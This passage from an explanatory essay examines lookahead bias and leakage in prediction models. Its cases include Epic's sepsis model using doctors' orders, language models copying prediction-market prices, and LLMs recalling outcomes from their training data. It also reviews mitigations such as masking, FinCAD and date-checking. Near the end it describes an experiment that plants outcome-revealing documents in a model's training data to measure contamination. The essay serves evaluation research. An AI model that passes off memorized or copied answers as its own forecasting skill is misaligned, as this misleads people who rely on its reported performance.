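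Suppose a doctor finds a patient confused and feverish, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record within minutes. A model that takes antibiotics as an input, as Epic's did, then raises the patient's risk score, and an hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have predicted sepsis an hour early, but its score rose because the doctor already suspected it. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the predictions made after a blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When they excluded only those made after an order for fluids, it fell to 0.61.

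Some of the fall has a less damaging explanation. The record holds less information early in a stay, so prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Perhaps 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model reflects its reliance on orders and the rest reflects the harder task, though this split is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, a hospital that wants an early warning needs to know how the model performs early in a stay.

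### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study by Wong and colleagues. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company objected that they had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model for their own patients, and had overlooked two published studies of it. Epic also told Jercich that Wong and colleagues had set the alert level low, as a hospital might for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that in real use the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Wong and colleagues had reported the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

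The objection about the alert level applies to the false alarms and the missed cases but not to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on where a hospital sets the alert. The definition of sepsis can change the AUROC. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) attributes the drop from Epic's figures at least in part to a more careful definition, and Singh also said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. But Kamran and colleagues used one definition throughout, so a difference in definition can't explain why their AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.47.

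In 2024 Epic responded that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, published by Becker's, reports that the company cited antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. These results are compatible with the low AUROC because they measure outcomes after a hospital began using the alerts. An alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion could still make the rest of the team act faster. But the evidence on speed is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, and EHRIntelligence reported on another in which clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher alert levels.

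External validations of Epic's sepsis model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Kamran and colleagues got an equally wide range from one hospital by changing only which predictions they counted. An AUROC for such a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which time window it covers. The same is true of the second version, which Epic released in November 2022.

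### Fixing time zero and listing what was known

Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing time zero before looking at the candidate inputs, much as trial registration commits researchers to a plan before they see results. Otherwise a team can keep a convenient input by moving time zero past it. Time zero also has to be set the same way for patients with and without the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake: researchers cut sepsis patients' records at onset but keep everyone else's through discharge. A model can then learn that a long stay, or coming off a ventilator, means no sepsis. If time zero is set at, say, 24 hours after admission for everyone, both groups' records cover the same period.

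The next safeguard is to filter entries by storage time, when they reached the hospital's computer system, instead of by the time they refer to. This would remove the last three rows of the invented record above. Storage time serves the same purpose as the second date in a point-in-time financial database. The filter works only if the hospital kept the storage times and any earlier versions of the entries, and MIMIC has neither for its ICD codes. Codes from a patient's previous admissions are safer, but Ramadan and colleagues warn that a hospital may have edited even those during a billing dispute.

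They also ask for a short "variable availability statement" in every article, giving the source and assumed timing of each class of inputs and how that timing fits the intended use. To write one, a team would have to ask clinicians and database staff what each timestamp means.

Filtering by storage time would not have caught the problem with Epic's model, because the antibiotic orders were already in the record when the model used them. They count as leakage only if the purpose is to warn doctors who don't yet suspect sepsis, in which case time zero must come before the doctors' first order. Even removing every order may not be enough. Lasko and colleagues note that a fever or a racing heart can make sepsis obvious at the bedside before anyone records it, and an alert at that point is of little use.

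### Storage times for web pages

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) apply the storage-time rule to language models that search the web. From 14 September 2026 they took 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, sent queries about them to four search services every two days, and stored the results with the time of retrieval. A result returned on a given day was public by then, whatever date the page carried. Only 36.8% of the pages had a date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day of retrieval, often because a preview of a match carried the date of the match.

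After the questions had settled, Tao and colleagues reran queries for 60 of them with the services' own date filters. The filtered results all but stated the outcome for 43% of the questions on one service, 60% on another (Tavily) and 92% on a third. The fourth had no suitable filter. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with the results stored from Tavily while the questions were open. A language model acting as judge also flagged 10% of the questions in the stored results, but most of those cases were false alarms or facts that were already public.

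### Language models that copy human forecasts

Storing search results on the day of the forecast keeps out later information but not other people's forecasts. A contract on a prediction market typically pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The price is public and correctly dated, but a model that repeats it relies on other people's judgment, just as a model that uses a correctly dated order for a blood culture relies on the doctor's.

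Paleka and colleagues call this piggybacking. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model that has seen the page can match the crowd by copying it, so a claim that the model forecasts as well as people becomes circular. The problem is worse on ForecastBench, which scores forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's own forecast, so a copied price counts as a perfect answer.

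Some tests openly give the model the crowd's forecast, which makes the forecast's influence easier to measure. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.085 on market questions when its prompt included the crowd's forecast, and a worse score of 0.104 when the prompt also included news articles. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* calls the crowd's forecast the most powerful single input for such questions.

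*AIA Forecaster* (2025) measures the separate effects of prices and search on 76 ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets. The researchers blocked the largest prediction-market sites, so the system could see a price only when it was given one.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
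| Language model and its own searches | 0.085 |
| Language model, its own searches and market price | 0.075 |

Giving the model the price closed about 42% of the gap between the model alone and the model with search. Comparing only systems that had seen the price could therefore hide much of the difference between good and poor research. The best earlier system on the full benchmark had scored 0.109 on these questions with the price in its prompt, and would have scored better by repeating the price unchanged.

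The fourth row is evidence that a language model can do more than copy the market's odds, although blocking the market sites does not block news articles that quote those odds. The advantage also disappeared on 1,610 harder questions from 322 actively traded markets, where the system scored 0.126 without the price and the market scored 0.111. A live test on 64 markets that had not yet closed ruled out leaked outcomes. The system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but with so few markets the difference is too small to be meaningful.

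Tao and colleagues also hid every search result that displayed the question's own market price. Across the 144 questions they could score, the four models they compared had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts, while the market had 0.176. In a separate trading exercise, they showed Gemini the price. Its disagreement with the market fell by about half, and its score improved by 0.018, which closed most of the gap but left it 0.010 worse than the market's.

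Paleka and colleagues propose scoring a system by its edge over the crowd, which lets the tester give it the market price openly. If the market puts an event at 70% and it happens, the market's Brier score is 0.09. A model that copies the price also scores 0.09 and has an edge of zero, while one that says 80% scores 0.04 and has an edge of 0.05. The average edge over many questions shows whether the model adds anything to the market's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* reports that blending its forecasts with the market's, with about a third of the weight on its own, scored 0.106 on the 1,610 harder questions, slightly better than the market alone. Tao and colleagues found no blend that beat the market, though they had far fewer questions and a simpler system that could not choose its own searches.

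A model that can see market prices can copy them, so its score is little evidence of how it would do on questions without a market, such as a company's internal deadlines. An availability statement for a forecasting test would therefore report whether the model could see human forecasts, from what date, and how it scored without them.

Blocking websites and hiding prices can't remove a forecast from the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues consider it likely that training data include pages from prediction markets, but they did not measure how much models copy from them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the last market price on or before the model's training cutoff, instead of the final price, which reflects later news. A model that had only memorized the crowd's forecast could match this baseline but would be unlikely to beat it. If nobody had placed a bet by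 the cutoff, the comparison uses the market's starting probability, which takes much less skill to beat. That probability is 50% unless the market's creator chose another figure.

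## Can a language model be kept from using what it remembers?

Frozen archives and storage times control what a model reads, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. An auditor can find and delete a late entry in a hospital database, but a remembered outcome has no row or timestamp among a model's billions of weights. Researchers therefore have to use the model's answers to infer what it remembers. They then try to stop it from using that memory by rewording the prompt, changing how the model computes its answer, or checking the answer afterwards.

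### Outcomes that nobody could have predicted

Llama 2 mentioned COVID-19 in response to other 2019 earnings calls besides Zoom's. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model the first 2,000 characters of 1,000 randomly chosen calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although they had told the model to consider only information up to the call. Pandemics or disease outbreaks came up in 8.0% of the answers, compared with 2.2% in the same test on calls from 2018.

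These mentions prove that later information reached the answers, but not that it made forecasts more accurate. To test accuracy, Sarkar and Vafa used elections to the US House of Representatives, because researchers often treat the result of a very close race as random. They gave Llama 2 biographies of the top two candidates in 732 races from 2014 to 2022 and told it to use only information from before election day. Even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. The conclusion that later information improved its accuracy depends on assuming that such races are unpredictable and that the biographies, which came from the website Ballotpedia, did not give away the result.

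Llama 2, from 2023, is long out of date. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested a somewhat later model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by asking it directly for past values. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, the questions covered economic variables, stock indexes, share prices and the dates of newspaper headlines between December 1989 and February 2025. The model recalled exact values from before its training cutoff in October 2023 and none from after it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's error for the S&P 500 was below 1% inside the training window.

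Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a backtest cannot establish a model's forecasting skill if the model has seen the outcomes, because a right answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. A wrong answer doesn't prove the memory is absent, so what a model recalls on request is only a lower bound on what its weights contain. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a simple linear formula fitted to a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer, often estimated economic and financial figures better than the model's written answers did. The wording of a question may also matter. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a test of four frontier models on 2,226 dated facts, in which each model is asked once to recall each fact and once to predict it. If a model picks the right value only when asked to predict, a tester who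 asks it to recall will underestimate what its weights contain.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to use nothing from after the as-of date. When Sarkar and Vafa removed this instruction from their earnings-call prompt, the share of answers that mentioned COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2%, so the instruction had prevented a little under half of the mentions. It may have done less to keep knowledge of the pandemic from influencing the answers, because a model can list the risks that the pandemic brought without naming COVID-19.

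An instruction to ignore information from after a certain date leaves that information in the model's weights. To obey it, the model would have to know when each thing it learned became public, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models can't judge this reliably. They tested newer models without search, using only an instruction about the date. On their 1,942 older questions, which had resolved before the training cutoffs, later information accounted for 5.2% of the influence on the forecasts of Qwen3.5-35B, a Chinese model from 2026, and 1.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both figures are several times those for the newer questions, whose outcomes the models could not have remembered. The method counts only the claims a model writes down as reasons, so it misses any memory that affects the forecast without being stated.

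### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces a company's name with a meaningless label to keep the model from using what it remembers about the company's later history. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested masking with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They asked the model whether each of about 311,000 headlines was good or bad news for a company's shares, first with the original wording and then with the company and its products replaced by "Blahblahblah". A simulated strategy, which ignored trading costs, made one-day bets on companies with good news and against those with bad news.

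| Headlines | Period | Average daily return, names shown | Average daily return, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| S&P 500 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Companies of all sizes | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| S&P 500 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

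GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so remembered outcomes could have raised the returns only in the first two rows. Hiding the names should have lowered those returns, but it raised them. Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Glasserman and Lin say returns were higher with company names hidden because general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan's shares. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the same news as good. The shares rose 6% immediately, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. If GPT-3.5 remembered the collapse, that memory made its one-day forecast worse. The experiment measures only the net effect of helpful and harmful memories, so the higher returns with hidden names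 don't show that lookahead bias was small.

Masking also assumes that the model can't work out what the tester has hidden. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. It identified 61% when they removed the products as well. In another 1,000 calls, from 2003 to 2022, they removed all years and month names, and GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years. Longer excerpts made companies easier to identify, so a headline probably hides its subject better than a full transcript does.

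Removing more text would make identification harder but would also remove evidence a forecaster could legitimately use. For example, Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" may mean one thing for a manufacturer and another for a technology company. Roy and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which the information lost through masking did more harm than the lookahead bias that masking was supposed to prevent.

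### Testing whether recall makes forecasts look better

A model might remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan, describes a test for whether a model uses what it remembers. In the June 2026 version, the researchers first give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". It assigns each answer a probability, and the researchers add those of "up" and "down" to get the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP. A LAP near 1 means the model is very likely to answer "up" or "down", and a LAP near 0 means it reports no memory of the price change.

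Kodak's shares jumped on 29 July 2020, after the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with a training cutoff in December 2023, put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999 when given only the company's name and the date.

A model can be confident and wrong, so Gao and colleagues checked the LAP against actual returns. The probability of "up" minus the probability of "down" predicted returns only in the half of the sample with the higher LAPs. The LAP also fell to almost zero at the training cutoff, staying below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about days in 2024.

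The model then reads 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, with company names and dates, and rates each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. A regression relates these forecasts to the next day's return:

return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (forecast × LAP) + company and date averages

The last coefficient, b₃, measures whether the forecast predicts returns better where recall is stronger. It was 0.162, and b₁ was 0.141. A forecast one step higher therefore went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it was certain of the outcome. In a second application, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending, b₃ was also positive but only just significant.

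To interpret b₃, Gao and colleagues split each outcome into a part that a forecaster could predict and a surprise. A clean forecast contains only the predictable part, while a contaminated one also contains a fraction of the surprise, and this fraction grows with the model's recall. If the model doesn't use its memory, b₃ is zero. If the forecast includes a little of the surprise, it moves less than the outcome, which includes all of it, so each point of forecast goes with more than a point of outcome. For example, if the surprise has four times the variance of the predictable part, the slope of outcome on forecast is 1 for a clean forecast and 1.6 for one that contains a quarter of the surprise.

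In the same example, the slope falls back to 1 if the entire surprise leaks into the forecast, because the forecast then equals the outcome. The proof that contamination makes b₃ positive therefore assumes that the slope rises with recall over the range in the data. A positive b₃ is evidence that the model uses its memory, but a b₃ of zero doesn't rule this out, and the size of b₃ doesn't measure how much of a score is due to memory.

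Large price movements could also produce a positive b₃. The average LAP was highest in 2020, at about 0.88, when share prices moved unusually far. If reading a headline correctly earned more in such periods, the forecast would look better at high LAPs even if the model used no memory of what happened. Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024 and found no significant b₃. But the LAP was almost zero throughout that year, so there was hardly any variation in it from which to estimate b₃. The forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, so the model had some real skill at reading headlines.

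### Was the text in the training data?

Membership tests estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data, often from how predictable the text is to the model. Roy and colleagues, who report that an earlier version of the LAP relied on one, examined how well five such tests work on financial forecasts. They used seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies. For any given date, a useful test should give higher scores to the models whose training data included that date.

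At first the tests seemed to do this well, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.99. But scores from different models are on different scales. Suppose a model trained through 2023 scores every text near 0.9 and one trained through 2019 scores every text near 0.3. For a text from 2021, the higher score correctly points to the newer model, but the newer model would also score higher on a text that neither had seen. After Roy and colleagues rescaled the scores within each model, the AUROCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about as good as guessing.

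The first version of Roy and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, reported that filtering out suspect forecasts raised a trading strategy's Sharpe ratio to 4.11. The second version withdraws this result because they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had annualized returns from dates about three weeks apart as if they were consecutive days. In the corrected comparison, dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

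Larger models may memorize more and be easier to test. But Roy and colleagues cite a study by Duan and colleagues that also found that membership tests performed close to chance on pretraining data. Even a perfect membership test would show only that the model had seen a text, not that a forecast relied on it.

### Trading before and after the cutoff

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measures memory by its effect on simulated profits. Language models make monthly decisions for a portfolio of five large technology stocks, from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five stocks earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points more or less than that each strategy earned.

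| Strategy | 2021 period | 2024 period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying the recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

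The 2021 period lies within the training data of the two Llama models and DeepSeek, but after the Pitinf models' cutoff of January 2020. Benhenda attributes the falls in the first three rows to lost memory. But random trading, which doesn't use memory, also fell by 10 points, so a large part of those falls could come from differences between the two periods. Six monthly decisions on five stocks are too few to separate the two explanations, and Benhenda calls the benchmark a proof of concept.

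PiT-Inference sells the Pitinf models, which are the only point-in-time models in the comparison. The company stands to gain from a benchmark in which its models maintain their performance and the performance of the free alternatives drops sharply. A replication by someone with no stake in selling the models would be more convincing.

### Subtracting the memory

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes a method called FinCAD, which tries to subtract the model's memory while it writes its answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. FinCAD computes the scores twice, once from the full prompt with the financial data and once from a prompt that leaves out the data and asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines them:

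adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that when the model has the data, "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1, which gives "buy" a probability of 73%. From memory alone, "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 0. With α at 0.5, the adjusted score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for "sell". The scores are now equal because the correction has removed the preference for buying, which came entirely from memory.

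The subtraction works only if the second prompt brings out the memory. A search program therefore tries different instructions on share prices from 2005 to 2015 and keeps the one that gets the model to recall the most price movements correctly. FinCAD also sets α separately for each company and date, raising it when the model is more confident than usual about that company and lowering it to zero otherwise. This is meant to spare stable beliefs, such as that Nvidia is a strong company, but such a belief can itself be hindsight. A model that learned it from news of Nvidia's success in the 2020s would bring it to a backtest set in 2012, and FinCAD would leave it in place.

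The researchers tested FinCAD on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which traded Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon shares from 2010 to 2020. On average, FinCAD reduced Starling-7B's returns the most, by 67.1%. Qwen2.5-14B's returns fell by 45.4% and Phi-4's by 19.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 26.5%, mainly because of Apple.

A lower return doesn't prove that FinCAD removed memory, because anything that made a model hold fewer shares would have cut its return. All five stocks rose enormously in those years, and the models could not bet against them. Even before the correction, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B between them beat buying and holding in only two of ten cases. The results for 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, are better evidence that the correction is selective, because FinCAD changed none of Phi-4's five runs and only two of Qwen2.5-14B's.

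Another experiment tested whether FinCAD makes a backtest a better guide to later performance. Eleven models traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the researchers ranked them by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. FinCAD raised the average correlation across all possible groups of seven models from 0.779 to 0.846. Masking lowered it to 0.547, and a more forceful instruction to ignore later events lowered it to 0.482.

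The improvement depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked second in the original backtest but seventh in 2025. FinCAD lowered its backtest rank to fifth. Without that model, FinCAD no longer improved the correlation. The 330 groups of seven also overlap heavily, so they aren't independent tests.

FinCAD can remove legitimate knowledge too. When asked what it remembers about Apple in 2015, a model may draw both on Apple's growth up to that year, which any analyst would have known, and on later events, and the subtraction can't separate the two. The method also did some damage to general ability. With a fixed α of 0.9, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 21.3 percentage points, although the average change over five benchmarks was small for the other four models. The researchers acknowledge that some memory may remain and that they have not tested larger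 models. FinCAD also needs the scores for each token, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Checking when each claim became public

TimeSPEC, the claim-checking system that Zhang and colleagues used on search results, also targets the model's memory, because it checks every claim in the model's reasons, wherever the claim came from. If any claim became public too late, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which go through the same check. For the final forecast, the model receives only the question and the claims that passed.

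Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks to compare this with a simple instruction about the date. The table shows the model's score (higher is better) and the share of influence that came from later information.

| Task | Score, instruction only | Later information | Score, TimeSPEC | Later information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking five shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 | 26.0% | 0.613 | 12.2% |
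| Estimating basketball players' new salaries | 0.635 | 58.5% | 0.695 | 12.8% |
| Predicting US Supreme Court decisions | 0.815 | 11.7% | 0.818 | 5.9% |

On the first task, a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Nobody in early December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic, and Zhang and colleagues regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved then. That claim is too strong, because an eighth of the influence still came from later information. Unlike the instruction alone, TimeSPEC also lets the model search, so the change in score reflects both losing remembered outcomes and gaining new evidence. On the salary task, the score rose because the search found comparable earlier contracts.

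A date check also can't catch a memory that affects which facts the model cites. A model trained on text about the pandemic might rank a maker of cleaning products highly and cite its steady sales in 2018 as the reason. The claim is true and old enough to pass the check, but the model might not have cited it without that training.

The check can also discard legitimate knowledge. TimeSPEC treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it became public on 31 December, so a fact known since January 2023 fails the check when the as-of date is in June. Experts also rely on general impressions that they could not trace to a dated source, and the final step does not allow these. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks remembered outcomes without removing them from the weights. Keeping them out of the weights would require a model trained only on text from before the as-of date.

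## Does a drop in scores after the training cutoff measure contamination?

A tester who can't keep remembered outcomes out of a forecast can still try to measure how much they raise the score. The tester usually compares the model's average score on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its average on questions that resolved after. The model can't have read about outcomes from after its cutoff, so its score on the later questions seems to reflect real skill, and any advantage on the earlier ones seems to come from memory.

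### The cutoff as a natural experiment

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to programming problems from Codeforces, a website that has published them since 2010. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a training cutoff of September 2021, with 6,738 of the problems published before it and 1,378 after. As well as comparing averages, the researchers counted how often each problem's title or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tested whether the models did better on the widely copied problems.

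Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4 would pass a test case, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty. After the cutoff, the association disappeared. On Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles, the association before the cutoff was stronger, and neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff.

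The link with copying makes this better evidence than a drop in the average would be. Outdated knowledge alone would not obviously make models do better on the most copied problems. Even so, Roberts and colleagues say they can't rule out a hidden factor that affects both a problem's exposure and the models' success on it.

*AntiLeakBench* (2024) relies on the simpler comparison. It builds questions automatically from facts that have recently changed, finds that most models score worse after their cutoffs, and concludes that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. But some of the models started to decline before their cutoffs. The paper suggests that their training data probably contained less about the last few months before the cutoff, an explanation that doesn't involve leaked test answers.

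### Models that fail the check without having seen the answers

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. The training cutoff affects both recency and leakage, so a drop in scores after the cutoff measures the two effects together.

Independent evidence indicates that accuracy fades gradually. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. Over those five years, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was smooth, which surprised the researchers, and it continued even when they gave the models recent news articles to read. Leakage could still explain part of the early advantage, since the models had trained on news from the first years. The questions also have the weaknesses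 of sets that a language model writes from articles containing the answers.

Zhang and Stadie ruled out leakage by using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. The questions came from the archive of ForecastBench, which collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, and each had a crowd forecast from a prediction market or forecasting site. They scored each model by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's, so higher is better. For each model, they then split the questions at the median resolution date and subtracted the later half's average score from the earlier half's.

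Four of the five flagship models did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. An auditor using the usual check would have reported contamination in all four, although none could have memorized any of the outcomes. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant.

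MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This supports the stated cutoffs, because a model trained on text from after its stated cutoff should have kept its gap. Zhang and Stadie also take the result as evidence that recency caused the original gaps, since a longer period includes a wider range of distances from the cutoff.

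That second conclusion is less secure. GPT-5.5's own test period began only about two months before the shared one, yet its gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. Something particular to the questions that resolved in January and February 2026 may have produced much of the original gap. Subtracting the crowd's score removes some differences in difficulty between periods, but not necessarily all. A changing mix of questions undermines the usual check as much as recency does, because it also produces a gap without leakage.

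### Why more questions would not settle it

The problem isn't a shortage of data. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of forecasts and outcomes from one model can determine how much leakage improved its score. Their proof starts from an identity for the average Brier score:

observed score = leak-free score − leakage

The leak-free score is the score the model would have got using only legitimate information. The proof assumes that leakage never lowers the average score and is zero after the cutoff, but it makes no assumption about how the leak-free score changes over time.

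On questions from after the cutoff, the observed score is the leak-free score, but on questions from before it, the tester sees only the result of the subtraction. If a model averages 0.15 on the earlier questions and 0.20 on the later ones, every row of the table fits these results exactly.

| Leak-free score before the cutoff | Leakage | Observed score before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
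| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the model really was better at forecasting the earlier events. The usual check assumes the second row, where leak-free performance is the same in both periods. In the third, the earlier questions were harder, and leakage hid this. Scoring another million questions would give more precise estimates of the 0.15 and the 0.20, but would not show which row is correct.

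Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, leakage in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is absurd, because without leakage the model would have had to be certain and wrong every time. If a tester assumes that the model would have done at least as well as someone who always answers 50%, the leak-free score is at most 0.25, and leakage is between 0 and 0.10, which is twice the observed gap.

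The same reasoning applies when there is no drop. A model that averages 0.20 in both periods may have no leakage, or it may have faced harder questions before the cutoff and remembered enough answers to offset the difficulty. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already argued that nobody can recover a model's forecasting skill from outcomes it has trained on. Zhang and Stadie add recency as a separate obstacle. The proof shows that a tester still needs some outside information about the leak-free score before the cutoff.

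### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie's formula for the gain from a partial memory follows from their assumption about how leaked information moves a forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × leak-free forecast + w × outcome

Subtracting the outcome from both sides shows that the remaining error is (1 − w) times the leak-free error. The Brier score squares the error, so if b₀ is the leak-free Brier score, the new score is (1 − w)² × b₀. The improvement is the difference between the two:

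leakage = b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. Then b₀ is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and remembering the outcome could improve the score by at most 0.36.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Improvement | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |
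| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 100% |

If the leak-free forecast had been 0.9, b₀ would have been 0.01, and moving the forecast halfway to the outcome would have improved the score by less than 0.01. The average rate of contamination across a question set is therefore a poor guide to how much the score improved.

Squaring the error creates the large reward for a partial memory. That reward disappears on a programming test, where a solution either passes or fails. If a model would solve a problem 40% of the time without help and reproduces a memorized solution half the time, its success rate rises to 70%, a gain of 30 points out of a possible 60.

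The formula does not account for memories that mislead a model, as a memory of Allergan's failed merger may have misled GPT-3.5. On such a question, leakage makes the score worse, and no value of w between 0 and 1 can describe that effect.

### Planting the answers

Testing whether any of this holds in practice requires a model with a known amount of leakage. Zhang and Stadie created such a case with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model. They trained both further on the same 95 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and mixed in invented news reports and similar documents about ForecastBench questions. One copy's documents stated how the questions had resolved. The other copy, the control, got the same documents without the outcomes, so it gained the same background knowledge but not the answers.

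The experiment covered 988 questions that resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026 and that the original model wasn't already confidently getting right. It randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents in the training text. With no documents, the two copies' Brier scores differed by −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the extra training did not simply make one copy a better forecaster on everything. One document improved the score of the copy with the answers by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

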